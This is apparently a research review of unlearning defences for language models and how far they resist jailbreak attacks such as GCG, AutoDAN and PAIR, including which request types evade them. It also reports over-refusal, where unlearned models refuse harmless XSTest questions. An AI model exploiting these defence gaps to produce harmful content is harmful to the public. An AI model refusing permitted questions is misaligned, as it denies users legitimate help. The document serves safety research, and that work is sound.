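AdvExtent rewords the topics of AdvBench, so the two datasets differ more in wording than in subject. Against Llama-2 with CKU, GCG succeeded more often on AdvBench and AutoDAN more often on AdvExtent. The same was true of the undefended model, which suggests that each attack suits one dataset better. A more informative measure is the share of the undefended model's failures that CKU prevented. Under GCG, this share was 63% on AdvBench and 59% on AdvExtent. Under AutoDAN, it was 69% and 53%, which suggests that rewording weakened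 the protection somewhat.

The choice of attack made a larger difference. On the same AdvExtent requests, CKU prevented 96% of the failures under AIM but only 53% under AutoDAN. The GCG figures are probably too favourable, because Shi and colleagues reused three attack strings from Wei and colleagues, whereas an attacker with access to the weights could compute new ones against the defended model.

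The largest differences come from the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. The MaliciousInstruct tests vary the decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token from its probabilities. Without a system prompt, CKU lowered Llama-2's ASR from 92% to 71%, and the other defences in the comparison did no better, with rates of 73% to 85%. Adding a system prompt to the undefended model lowered ASR to 19%, a reduction of 73 points compared with 21 for CKU alone.

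These figures cast doubt on the idea that CKU works by removing knowledge. The system prompt does not change the weights, so the model has the same knowledge with and without it. The drop from 71% to 7% must therefore largely reflect the model's readiness to refuse. However, the 71% does not prove that the harmful knowledge survived, because the scoring rule also counts wrong or nonsensical answers as successful attacks. Shi and colleagues attribute CKU's lead over the other defences in these tests to effective removal of harmful knowledge, but a count of refusal phrases cannot establish that.

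CKU's effect may also depend on the model. In the table, Llama-2 and Llama-3 have similar results. Where their results overlap with those of Shi and colleagues, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, reprint the earlier figures, so these are not an independent replication. They add a harder test that combines 50 AdvBench requests with 70,000 jailbreak prompts from six methods. CKU lowered ASR from 21.15% to 8.15% on Llama-2, but only from 16.43% to 14.10% on Llama-3. Both models faced the same requests and collection of attacks, so these don't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues were promoting a competing defence, and they may not have tuned CKU for Llama-3 as carefully as its developers would have.

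They attribute such failures to the weights that unlearning leaves unchanged. In a model unlearned with Eraser, they compared the weights that mattered most for plain harmful requests with those that mattered most for successful jailbreaks. The two groups overlapped little in the middle layers, so the jailbreaks seemed to produce harmful output through largely different weights. CKU could have the same problem because it leaves most weights unchanged by design, but they did not include it in the analysis.

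None of these comparisons isolates the effect of domain. Doing so would require varying the domain of the requests while keeping the attack, the system prompt and the scoring rule fixed. Shi and colleagues report no results by domain, so their tables give only weak support for the claim about datasets and no direct evidence for the claim about domains. The later section on RMU and SoSBench covers experiments that separate domains.

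### No test of explanations

Shi and colleagues report no experiment on nuanced explanations. The requests in their safety tests are openly harmful, so the results cannot show how CKU handles ambiguous ones. Their scoring rule also gives a curt apology and a careful explanation the same score if both contain a refusal phrase. In the paper's opening illustration, an unlearned model claims ignorance of a harmful subject, then offers suggestions that are still harmful. The scoring rule would count such a response as safe if it contained a refusal phrase.

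CKU leaves ordinary conversation almost intact. On MT-Bench, which rates answers in two-turn conversations, it lowered Llama-2's score from 6.35 to 6.26 and Llama-3's from 8.26 to 8.14. Average accuracy on five other tests fell by 0.03 and 0.06 points, respectively. But ordinary conversation seldom calls for a refusal, so these tests of general ability don't measure how well the models refuse harmful requests or explain their refusals.

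CKU's training gives some reason to expect the weakness. Its loss has no term for refusals, so any explanation in a refusal must come from the model's earlier safety training. Wei and colleagues found that about 3% of the weights in Llama-2-chat models matter for refusing but little for general ability. Removing them raised ASR from 0 to over 90%. Such weights would tend to score low on Alpaca, so CKU may leave many of them unprotected. CKU's low ASR in most settings shows that the model still refuses, but the content of its refusals could have changed. Testing this would require comparing refusals of the same requests before and after CKU.

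Wang and colleagues provide the closest available measurement, which is how often a model refuses the harmless questions in XSTest. CKU lowered this over-refusal rate from 28.80% to 25.56% on Llama-2 but raised it from 3.20% to 5.11% on Llama-3. The rate does not measure whether the model explains its refusals.

### SafeLLM and the tracing of harmful tokens

CKU looks for weights to protect. SafeLLM, a defence from August 2025, looks for the parts of the model that produce harmful words. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, begin with a response from the model. An external classifier and the model itself each estimate how likely the response is to be harmful, and SafeLLM combines the two estimates. If the result exceeds a threshold, SafeLLM traces the response to the feed-forward networks, another name for the MLPs. The output of such a network is a sum:

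$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed vector in the weights, and $m_i$ is how strongly the input $x$ activates it. The dot product of $m_i v_i$ and a token's vector estimates how much this component promotes the token. SafeLLM combines these estimates with the token's log-probability and selects the highest-scoring token as its target. It then switches off each layer's feed-forward network in turn to find the layer where this lowers the target's probability most.

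SafeLLM edits the weights $W_0$ of the most influential layers by solving for a change $\Delta$:

$$\min_{\Delta}\;\lVert (W_0+\Delta)K_s - V\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \Delta K_c\rVert \le \theta\,\lVert K_c\rVert$$

$K_s$ holds the layer's inputs for the harmful token, and $V$ holds the outputs that should replace the old ones. $K_c$ holds inputs from harmless text. The constraint lets any weight in the layer change, as long as the outputs on the harmless text change little. CKU restricts only which weights can change, so it doesn't guarantee that those outputs will stay close to the originals.

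The constant $\theta$ sets how much change is acceptable. On Vicuna-7B, raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered ASR from 18.4% to 3.1%. Raising it to 0.5 lowered ASR to 1.3%, but the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, dropped from 68.8% to 45.8%.

Li, Wu and colleagues describe the forgetting as irreversible, but they did not try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. In one example, an answer about forged money, the probability of a single word fell from 0.350 to about six in a billion. Like perplexity, this measurement does not test paraphrases.

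They claim that SafeLLM has the lowest ASR across all combinations of model and attack, but their results contradict this. The table gives ASR in per cent, first under jailbreak prompts and then in a retest with the same categories of prompts. The harmful questions come from StrongReject and GPTFuzzer.

| Model | Questions | Eraser | Safe Unlearning | CKU | SafeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | StrongReject | 8.7 / 8.6 | 6.9 / 6.8 | 6.5 / 6.5 | 6.2 / 5.8 |
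| Vicuna-7B | GPTFuzzer | 7.3 / 7.4 | 6.7 / 6.6 | 6.1 / 6.3 | 6.5 / 6.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | StrongReject | 8.1 / 8.4 | 6.9 / 6.7 | 8.4 / 8.6 | 7.9 / 7.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | GPTFuzzer | 8.2 / 8.1 | 6.7 / 6.6 | 7.4 / 7.5 | 6.7 / 6.2 |
| GPT-J-6B | StrongReject | 7.3 / 7.3 | 7.1 / 7.4 | 6.9 / 7.0 | 6.8 / 6.3 |
| GPT-J-6B | GPTFuzzer | 7.8 / 7.6 | 7.4 / 7.6 | 6.1 / 6.3 | 5.7 / 5.2 |

SafeLLM has the lowest rate in seven of the twelve comparisons and ties for lowest in two. CKU beats it once on Vicuna, and Safe Unlearning beats it twice on Llama-2. Many of the gaps are under one point. The description of another experiment has a similar error. Li, Wu and colleagues report an ASR of 5.9% and a false positive rate of 2.6% for their preferred way of combining the two harm estimates, but the table gives 6.3% and 3.5%.

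The comparison also suggests that CKU's measured effect depends heavily on the test. On Llama-2-7B-chat, Li, Wu and colleagues found that CKU lowered ASR on the StrongReject questions from 84.1% to 8.4%, a 90% reduction. The reduction was 61% in the mixed-attack test of Wang and colleagues, and 23% when Shi and colleagues varied the decoding settings without a system prompt. These studies used different requests and attacks, and possibly different scoring rules, so domain is only one of several possible explanations.

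### TruthfulQA and ambiguous requests

Li, Wu and colleagues also tested whether unlearning harms a model's general knowledge. Their tests included TruthfulQA, which they described as measuring truthfulness under ambiguous queries. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 37.2% both before unlearning and after either CKU or SafeLLM. No defence changed the score of any of the three models by more than 0.2 points.

TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, so these results don't answer the concern about ambiguous contexts. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, in categories such as health, law and finance. These questions are difficult for a model because it may have learned the same mistakes from human text. For example, whether people use only a tenth of their brains has a settled answer, which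 a model can give without judging the user's intent.

Ambiguous requests require judgement. Someone who asks where to buy a large amount of potassium nitrate may run a farm or may plan to hurt people, and a model cannot tell which from the text alone. A good response might give general information and ask about the purpose. A model that refused every such question without a reason could still keep its TruthfulQA score, because the test includes no such requests.

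## Safe Unlearning and requests with no fixed answer

Knowledge-removal defences depend on forgetting that spreads beyond the forget set. The tests of Eraser and CKU provide little evidence of this spread, because most of the test requests cover topics from the training data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues at Tsinghua University measured it directly in the study that introduced Safe Unlearning (first posted July 2024, revised May 2025). Their models resisted most jailbreaks on unseen requests. The main exception was PAIR, an automated jailbreak method, which often succeeded with open-ended requests, such as those for persuasive articles built on false claims.

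### Results on unseen requests

Zhang and colleagues randomly split the 200 standard requests in HarmBench into equal halves for training and testing. For each training request, GPT-4o wrote a refusal with reasons, and an uncensored version of Llama-3-8B wrote a harmful answer. The researchers checked the responses by hand and replaced poor ones. They included no jailbreak prompts in the training data.

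The HarmBench team chose requests that differ from one another, so the test half should not contain rewordings of the training half. But the split was random, so both halves cover the same broad subjects, such as biological hazards. The test therefore measures whether unlearning spreads to new requests better than it measures whether unlearning spreads to new areas of harm.

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, on the unseen requests. "Manual" stands for ten hand-written jailbreak prompts. The last column is the perplexity of harmful answers to the same requests.

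| Model | Training | Plain | Manual | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Retain set only | 67.0 | 74.2 | 94.0 | 87.0 | 73.0 | 92.0 | 1.84 |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal training | 34.0 | 27.3 | 77.0 | 84.0 | 65.0 | 85.0 | 1.96 |
| Mistral-7B | RMU | 2.0 | 14.6 | 18.0 | 23.0 | 52.0 | 3.0 | 4,580 |
| Mistral-7B | Circuit Breaker | 0 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 0 | 21,500 |
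| Mistral-7B | Safe Unlearning | 1.0 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 26.0 | 0 | 763,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Retain set only | 25.0 | 67.8 | 91.0 | 73.0 | 80.0 | 87.0 | 1.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal training | 17.0 | 54.3 | 78.0 | 68.0 | 69.0 | 88.0 | 1.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 0 | 0.5 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 0 | 33,700 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Circuit Breaker | 0 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 0 | 1,760,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safe Unlearning | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 | 0 | 589,000 |

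The simple average of the six rates was 6.3% on Mistral and 3.5% on Llama with Safe Unlearning, compared with about 62% on both with refusal training. Circuit Breaker did about as well as Safe Unlearning, while RMU protected Llama much better than Mistral.

The "retain set only" models were trained only on the 1,000 harmless dialogues. Every other model was also trained on these dialogues, so the comparison isolates the effect of the safety data. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken a model's refusals, so the "retain set only" results probably exaggerate how vulnerable the released models are and how much each defence would improve them.

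Safe Unlearning protected the unseen requests almost as well as the training requests. On Llama, PAIR succeeded with 14% of the training requests and 15% of the unseen ones. On Mistral, the rates were 17% and 26%, a gap that may reflect chance or a difference in difficulty between the two halves of the request set. GCG succeeded with 55% of one half and 73% of the other against the Llama model that had trained on neither.

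Zhang and colleagues conclude that a defence must make harmful answers improbable enough to stop jailbreaks. Their best evidence comes from direct preference optimisation, which they ran on the same data with two values of its constant $\beta$. On Llama, the large value left the perplexity of unseen harmful answers at 2.2, and PAIR succeeded 48% of the time. The small value raised perplexity to 855,000 and lowered PAIR's success rate to 14%. The relationship between perplexity and PAIR's success rate is less consistent across methods. On Mistral, RMU had a far higher perplexity than preference optimisation with the large $\beta$ (4,580 compared with 39.9), yet PAIR succeeded more often against RMU (52% compared with 41%).

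General ability barely changed under Safe Unlearning. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Mistral's score fell from 59.7 to 58.9 and Llama's from 67.8 to 67.4. But Llama refused many more harmless questions than before, as the next section discusses.

### Larger models and less favourable tests

Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters, again using unseen requests. Safe Unlearning lowered GCG's success rate from 65% to 4% on the smallest model, from 59% to 5% on the 14-billion-parameter model and from 53% to 1% on the largest. Prefilling failed every time, and the hand-written prompts succeeded less than 1% of the time. After refusal training, GCG still succeeded in 62% to 64% of cases. Safe Unlearning's only noticeable drawback was a drop in the smallest model's MT-Bench score from 6.21 to 6.05.

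The spread of forgetting doesn't seem to depend on one model family or size. But the Qwen2.5 checks left out PAIR, the attack that had exposed the main weakness, and did not test RMU or Circuit Breaker. It is unclear whether larger models have more, less or the same trouble with open-ended requests.

An earlier version of the study, *Safe Unlearning* (2024), reported the effect with even less data. Training Vicuna-7B on 20 harmful requests cut the attack success rate on unseen jailbroken requests from 82.6% to 7.7%.

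Other groups have obtained weaker results. In Wang and colleagues' mixed-attack test, Safe Unlearning lowered ASR from 21.15% to 13.45% on Llama-2 but only from 16.43% to 15.65% on Llama-3. They started from released chat models that already resisted most of the attacks, which left less room for improvement.

The baseline in *Exclusive Unlearning* that unlearns listed harmful examples challenges the ripple effect more directly. It combined gradient ascent on 40,000 examples with training on medical data to keep the model useful. On four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, ASR was 0% for plain harmful questions from other collections, but between 21% and 42% when the same questions were placed inside jailbreak prompts. The rates were highest on OLMo-2-7B, where training on the medical data alone gave an ASR only slightly higher, at about 46%.

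In that experiment, forgetting spread to new questions but much less to new prompts, although the case for unlearning over refusal training is that the prompt should not matter. The result shows that a large forget set does not guarantee a ripple effect. It does not refute the Tsinghua findings, because the baseline differs from Safe Unlearning in several ways, including its forgetting loss and its lack of refusal training.

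### Why forgetting spread

Zhang and colleagues attribute the ripple effect to similarities among harmful answers. Harmful answers cluster together in the hidden states of both Llama and Mistral. When two answers have similar hidden states, the later layers process them similarly, so a weight change that makes one answer improbable tends to make the other improbable too.

Harmful answers also share steps and phrases. A reference to false identity papers appears in answers to both a training request and an unseen request on another subject. Its probability in the unseen answer fell from 0.153 to about two in ten million. Some harmful expressions absent from the training data also became improbable. The word "criminal" in one unseen answer dropped from 0.510 to about four in a hundred thousand. Openings such as "Here's a plan", which are harmless in themselves, became improbable too. Zhang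 and colleagues report that they checked by hand and found these patterns in most of the unseen answers.

The evidence for clustering is weaker than that for shared wording. In the plots, the harmless answers respond to different questions from the harmful ones, so the two groups may be separate partly because they differ in subject or style. A more convincing test, which Zhang and colleagues did not try, would be to remove every training answer that shares a step with the test answers, train again, and see whether forgetting still spreads.

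### Lost facts and suppressed answers

The same results would appear if the model had kept most of the facts and learned to suppress text that reads like a harmful answer. The paper's title, *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, gives a reason to suspect this. An answer about theft contains no chemistry, so training a model to forget it can't directly erase facts about explosives. The effect must spread through something the two answers share, such as a step, a tone or an opening phrase.

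The perplexities also fit suppression better than ignorance. Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. A model that lacked the facts would have a much lower perplexity, because it could still predict grammar and common words. After Safe Unlearning, the perplexity of unseen harmful answers was 589,000. The model gives some tokens in these answers much less probability than an equal split would, so it still distinguishes them from other tokens and suppresses them.

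"Here's a plan" carries no knowledge that a model could lose, so it can only have become less probable through suppression. But the model learned to do more than avoid such openings, because prefilling, which supplies the opening, succeeded with none of the unseen requests. Specific words in the middle of the answers also became improbable. To suppress these too, the model would have to recognise a harmful answer partway through and steer away from it at each step.

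The models mostly kept harmless knowledge related to the forgotten answers. GPT-4o wrote 100 harmless questions on nearby subjects, such as how cash machines work or what legal uses a virtual private network has. After Safe Unlearning, Llama gave detailed and useful replies to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%. This is good for ordinary users, but it also means that many of the facts needed for a harmful answer are still in the model. Barez and colleagues warned that a model can assemble a dangerous capability from such harmless pieces. The questions did not ask for the harmful steps themselves, so the result doesn't show whether the model has lost those.

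*RippleBench* offers related evidence about other methods. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) use the term "ripple effect" differently, for any unintended change in knowledge related to the target of an edit. They define it as a curve over distance:

$$\mathcal{R}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c'\,:\,d(c,c')=x}\big[\,U(\theta,c') - U(\theta',c')\,\big]$$

Here $c$ is the topic to forget, $c'$ is a topic at distance $x$ from it, and $U$ is the accuracy of the original model $\theta$ or the unlearned model $\theta'$ on questions about $c'$. Rinberg and colleagues built the test from 584 topics taken from the biology questions of WMDP. They retrieved related Wikipedia articles and had a language model write multiple-choice questions about them. They tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including RMU and Circuit Breaker but not Safe Unlearning.

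Accuracy fell most on questions near the forgotten topics and, for nearly all methods, recovered on questions about more distant ones. But it fell far less on the closest questions than on the original WMDP questions, even when a new question covered the same topic in different words. Rinberg and colleagues interpret this as evidence that current methods suppress particular wordings but leave the underlying concepts largely in place. Part of the gap may exist because a model can answer some of the questions without the specific knowledge. In a human trial, people who had not seen the relevant facts still answered 46% to 48% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing.

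Forgetting spread widely when Zhang and colleagues looked at harmful answers, but stayed narrow when Rinberg and colleagues looked at factual questions. A method that suppresses harmful answers as a kind of text would produce both results.

If the lost behaviour returned quickly after harmless training, that would also suggest suppression. *Exclusive Unlearning* proposes training a model to forget everything outside a chosen field. When the method's developers fine-tuned one of these models on 400 ordinary instructions, ASR rose from nearly zero to about 40%, and they concluded that the harmful capabilities had been hidden rather than erased. Zhang and colleagues report no such test of Safe Unlearning.

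Suppressing common phrases can also disrupt harmless conversations. Ren et al. (2025), in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, found that certain tokens in an ordinary user's prompt can trigger unlearning behaviour and make the model less useful. To confine forgetting to its intended scope, they add a term to the training loss.

### Open-ended requests under PAIR

After Safe Unlearning, PAIR still succeeded with 26% of the unseen requests on Mistral and 15% on Llama, while every other attack in the table succeeded with 5% or less. With 100 requests per model, the 95% confidence intervals are about 18% to 35% for Mistral and 9% to 23% for Llama. Zhang and colleagues examined the failures and found that many involved open-ended requests, such as one for a persuasive article disputing the death toll of a historical atrocity. They attribute these failures to dispersed knowledge, meaning harmful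 content that a writer can compose in many ways, so it doesn't depend on a fixed set of facts or steps.

For example, any two bread recipes will mention flour, yeast, kneading and an oven, so training a model to make one recipe improbable would also affect most of what the other needs. But two essays on why a town should build a new library could share almost nothing, because one might be about children's reading and the other about property values. Unlearning the first essay would then leave the second's arguments intact.

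Zhang and colleagues draw the same contrast with harmful requests. They sampled two answers to a request for weapon-building instructions and two versions of the article about the atrocity. The two sets of instructions shared materials and steps, while the articles used different arguments. Safe Unlearning trains on one harmful answer per request, so a model can forget one version of an article and still write another. This also explains why PAIR succeeded on 14% to 17% of the training requests.

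The explanation is plausible but thinly supported. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many failures involved open-ended requests, or how many open-ended requests the model handled safely. They compare answers to only two requests and do not measure dispersion. Even their two articles overlap, since both question the reliability of the evidence and allege political motives. Such claims follow almost directly from the request, so the content of this kind of article is more constrained than the contrast suggests.

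Dispersion also can't be the whole cause, because it is a property of the request and every attack in the table used the same 100 requests. If the model kept the material for persuasive articles, AutoDAN and GCG should have been able to elicit it too, but they succeeded with at most 5% of the requests. Something about PAIR must matter as well. Perhaps its prompts lead to answers that look less like the harmful text in the forget set.

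That possibility fits the idea that the model suppresses a kind of text. A persuasive article on a false claim reads much like one on a true claim, whereas step-by-step instructions for a crime resemble the training answers. The model might fail to suppress the article because it looks ordinary, regardless of how many arguments the article could include. For the same reason, the classifier that scores the responses may be less accurate on articles than on instructions. Even its overall error rate of about 5.5% could account for several of the 15 failures on Llama.

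Baseline results for open-ended requests are also missing. Before any defence was applied to Llama, PAIR succeeded with 80% of the unseen requests. If that 80% included nearly all of the open-ended requests, the later failures might reflect the original model's poor safeguards against such requests rather than a special difficulty in unlearning them. The abstract for the NeurIPS 2025 version describes the difficult cases as the "generalization boundary" of the ripple effect. In the study's later tests on AIR-Bench, covered in the next section, two other kinds of request fall beyond that boundary.

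### Measuring dispersion

A direct test would give each request a dispersion score before anyone attacks the model. Researchers could sample $k$ answers to a request independently, reduce each answer $i$ to a set $C_i$ of distinct steps or claims, and compute the average overlap between pairs:

$$O = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{|C_i\cap C_j|}{|C_i\cup C_j|}$$

An overlap of 1 means every answer has the same content, and 0 means no two answers share anything. Suppose two bread recipes have eight steps each and share six. Together they contain ten distinct steps, so their overlap is 0.6. Two essays that make five arguments each and share one have an overlap of one ninth, or about 0.11.

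The answers should come from several uncensored models, because a single model may repeat the same arguments and make a request look more concentrated than it is. Zhang and colleagues used one model to generate both the training answers and the answers behind their perplexity figures, so those figures may partly reflect that model's style. The scoring would need to count paraphrases of a claim as the same claim, and people should check a sample of the matches.

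If dispersion causes the failures, attacks should succeed more often as the overlap falls. A test of this would have to compare requests that the model answered equally often before unlearning, and separate dispersion from form. Most procedures are lists of steps with a high overlap, and most articles are prose with a low one. But hardly any two people would write the same list of ways to save money on groceries, and explanations of why the seasons change are prose with nearly fixed content. Testing harmful requests with all four combinations of form and overlap would show whether attack success varies with the overlap or the form. The 15 failures on Llama are too few for this analysis, which would need several hundred requests.

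Researchers could test the cause more directly by varying the forget set. They could train on one, five or twenty different answers to each request, then measure the perplexity of answers the model has not seen. If the request is for a procedure, training on one answer should already make the others improbable. If it is for an article and dispersion is the cause, each extra answer should help only a little, because it covers only its own arguments. If the model instead suppresses a kind of text, training on one article should be enough to make others in the same style improbable.

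## Ambiguous requests: AIR-Bench and XSTest

A request is ambiguous when its text alone does not show whether it is harmful, because that depends on intent, context or policy. Zhang and colleagues confined the main Safe Unlearning experiments to questions that a model should never answer, so the results provide little evidence about ambiguous requests. Two other tests in their study are more relevant. AIR-Bench 2024 includes ordinarily worded requests whose purpose or legality is disputed, while XSTest consists mainly of harmless questions with alarming wording.

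### Harms defined by law and company policy

*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes its categories of harm from eight government regulations in the European Union, the United States and China, and from 16 policies of nine AI companies. It arranges the risks in four levels, with 16 categories at the second level, 45 at the third and 314 at the fourth. Language models drafted most of the 5,694 prompts, and people revised them. GPT-4o grades each response. A refusal scores 1, an answer that helps with the risky activity scores 0 even with an ethical warning, and an unclear response scores 0.5.

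Zhang and colleagues sampled 15 questions from each of the 16 second-level categories, 240 in all, and ran the GCG attack on Llama-3.1-8B after Safe Unlearning. One response changes a category's rate by almost seven points, so the types of failure are more informative than the ranking of the categories. Besides the open-ended requests that had already caused problems under PAIR, they identified two kinds of request to which forgetting did not reliably spread.

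Some requests are harmful without saying anything openly harmful. Zhang and colleagues put most of the failures in discrimination, hate and child harm in this group. Their example is a prompt to sort people's profiles by nationality, which can produce a biased result. The model needs only to read and sort the profiles, using the same skills it would use to sort a list of library books. A forget set could include the sorted list as a harmful answer, but the list contains no dangerous fact or step for the model to unlearn. The list also looks like any other, so a model that has learned to suppress harmful-sounding answers has little to detect.

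In other cases the harm depends on who is asking or on which rules apply. Many failures in operational misuse, violence and extremism, privacy and sexual content were of this kind. A farmer might build a chemical sprayer to treat crops, and someone else might build the same device to hurt people. A dating script for young adults may be acceptable under one company's policy and forbidden under another's. These cases involve knowledge that could be removed, but the model would then be unable to help legitimate users such as the farmer.

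Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to the nature of the harms, but gaps in the training data could also explain some of the failures. The forget set came from HarmBench, which Zeng and colleagues found covers only 12 of their 45 third-level categories. The missing categories include discrimination against protected groups. Adding examples of biased sorting to the forget set would help separate the two explanations. If the model still failed on new examples, the lack of removable knowledge would be the more likely cause.

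It is also debatable whether every successful attack in these categories is a failure. Zeng and colleagues wanted each prompt to show an intention that a human reader would recognise as risky, but one of their examples only asks a bank's assistant to decide on a $50,000 loan for a customer with a good credit score. The prompt counts as risky because regulators are concerned about automated decisions. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everything may not be ideal, since requirements differ between jurisdictions and uses.

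Policies also change. In January 2024 OpenAI removed military and warfare content from the risks listed in its usage policy, so an answer that broke the old policy could comply with the new one. Later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10% of the prompts in that category. A developer can revise a policy in a day but would have to train an unlearned model further to restore its knowledge.

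*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) also criticises the evaluation, but for using single messages and testing the model in isolation from its users and the system around it. This matters most for ambiguous requests, because in a conversation a model could ask what the sprayer is for before deciding how much to explain.

### Over-refusal on XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions with vocabulary similar to that of unsafe ones, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, as in buying a can of coke, and others apply a violent verb to a harmless target, as in killing weeds in a garden. Further types cover video games, definitions, historical events and fictional characters. It also has 200 unsafe counterparts with small changes in wording, so that a model that answers everything does not appear well calibrated.

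Llama-2-70B-chat with its original system prompt refused 38% of the safe questions outright and partly refused another 21.6%. It described the question about a can of coke as a request for something illegal. Röttger and colleagues attribute such errors to lexical overfitting, in which a model becomes too sensitive to particular words. These results are from 2023, but researchers still use the questions to measure over-refusal.

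All 250 safe questions in XSTest have a clear meaning, so any refusal is an error. XSTest therefore tests whether safety training has made a model refuse safe questions that contain alarming language, not how well the model handles real ambiguity.

Zhang and colleagues ran the safe questions on every model in their main comparison. The table gives the over-refusal rate as a percentage. The methods are those already described, including direct preference optimisation with a large and a small $\beta$.

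| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retain set only | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Refusal training | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Preference optimisation, large $\beta$ | 17.6 | 8.8 |
| Preference optimisation, small $\beta$ | 24.4 | 35.6 |
| RMU | 2.0 | 11.6 |
| Circuit Breaker | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| Safe Unlearning | 7.2 | 29.6 |

On Llama, Safe Unlearning raised the number of refused questions from 10 to 74, while Circuit Breaker raised it only to 13. On Mistral, Circuit Breaker led to more refusals than Safe Unlearning (25 compared with 18), though a gap of seven questions could easily be chance. RMU had the lowest rate on Mistral, but on Llama its rate was more than twice Circuit Breaker's. A low over-refusal rate on one model therefore does not show that a method's rate is low in general.

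The two methods with the highest over-refusal rates on Llama make harmful answers less probable and refusals more probable at the same time. This combination may teach a model to refuse whenever a harmful answer seems possible. Neither suppressing harmful answers nor training on refusals is enough to explain the high rates alone. On Llama, Circuit Breaker and Safe Unlearning raised the perplexity of the training answers to similar levels, 1.95 million and 1.73 million, yet their over-refusal rates differ almost sixfold. Refusal training alone left Llama with a rate of 4.4%. The combination had a much smaller effect in Safe Unlearning on Mistral, but Zhang and colleagues used a lower learning rate for that model, so the difference may not come from the model itself.

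The low rates for Circuit Breaker and RMU may be too favourable, because both methods can produce garbled text, which a search for refusal phrases would miss. When Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal in their own Circuit Breaker models, they added a perplexity check to the keyword search. Zhang and colleagues do not specify how they scored garbled replies to XSTest. If they counted only recognisable refusals, the table leaves out any garbled replies, which would be useless to users.

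### Why a model can keep the facts and still refuse

After Safe Unlearning, the same Llama model gave useful answers to 97 of 100 harmless questions related to the forgotten material. The 29.6% refusal rate came from a different kind of question, so the two results may not conflict.

For each related question, GPT-4o received a harmful question with its answer and had to write a harmless question that drew on similar knowledge. One example in its instructions turned a guide to spreading malware into a question about how to test and distribute a program. This example keeps some of the subject but replaces the alarming words with neutral ones, whereas XSTest often keeps an alarming word and changes the subject.

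A model that refuses in response to alarming words would do well on the related questions and badly on XSTest. Missing knowledge probably does not explain the XSTest refusals, because forgetting how to commit crimes should not make a model forget how to gut a fish. The results therefore suggest that Llama kept much of the harmless knowledge and became more likely to refuse questions that sounded dangerous. Asking why fireworks explode combines a nearby subject with an alarming word, and neither rate predicts how the model would respond.

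The 97% should also be treated with some caution as evidence that harmless knowledge survived. Another example in GPT-4o's instructions took an answer about insider trading that mentioned a virtual private network as a minor detail, and derived from it a question about the uses of such networks. Questions this far from the main subject are easy to answer after unlearning. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) warns that fixed test sets can miss subtle losses outside their scope, so it generates new questions for each model. These questions revealed failures that existing evaluations had missed. Zhang and colleagues leave a systematic study of lost harmless knowledge to future work.

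### Adding borderline examples to the training data

A developer can try to reduce over-refusal by adding harmless questions with alarming wording to the retain set. Zhang and colleagues recommend this and cite Circuit Breaker as a demonstration. For Circuit Breaker, Zou and colleagues included XSTest in the retain set, alongside ordinary conversations. They measured over-refusal on 500 non-toxic English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. With Circuit Breaker, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral-7B and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3-8B. A version of Mistral trained against jailbreaks by another method refused 10.6% of the requests.

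These rates are fairly low, but they do not show how much XSTest contributed. Zou and colleagues ran ablation experiments, changing one part of the training at a time, to test the added refusals, the harmful examples without user requests and the choice of loss function. They did not test the borderline questions separately. Refusals on Llama-3 nearly tripled even with those questions in training. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without them and measure over-refusal on other questions, since a model trained on XSTest may have learned the right response to each item.

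The remedy should work best when the right answer is clear. A model should clearly explain how to kill a Python process, so that question belongs in the retain set. The chemical sprayer request is harder to place, because the retain set would preserve the instructions for an attacker and the forget set would deny them to a farmer. More examples of the same request would not settle which set it belongs in.

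### Identical words from different users

The sprayer illustrates a limit on any method that changes only the weights. A model's weights $\theta$ and the text $x$ in front of it determine the probability of every possible answer $y$. If two users send exactly the same text, including the earlier conversation and any system prompt, then

$$P_\theta(y\mid x,\text{farmer}) = P_\theta(y\mid x,\text{attacker}) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

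Unlearning replaces $\theta$ with new weights $\theta'$, which changes the answer for both users in the same way. A larger forget set or a better loss function cannot separate the users, because the model never receives the information that distinguishes them.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that a safety system needs information about the user that is hard to fake in order to handle requests in what he calls the grey zone. One of his examples is a question about which features of viruses human antibodies recognise. A student may need the answer for an exam, and an attacker may want it as one piece of a larger plan.

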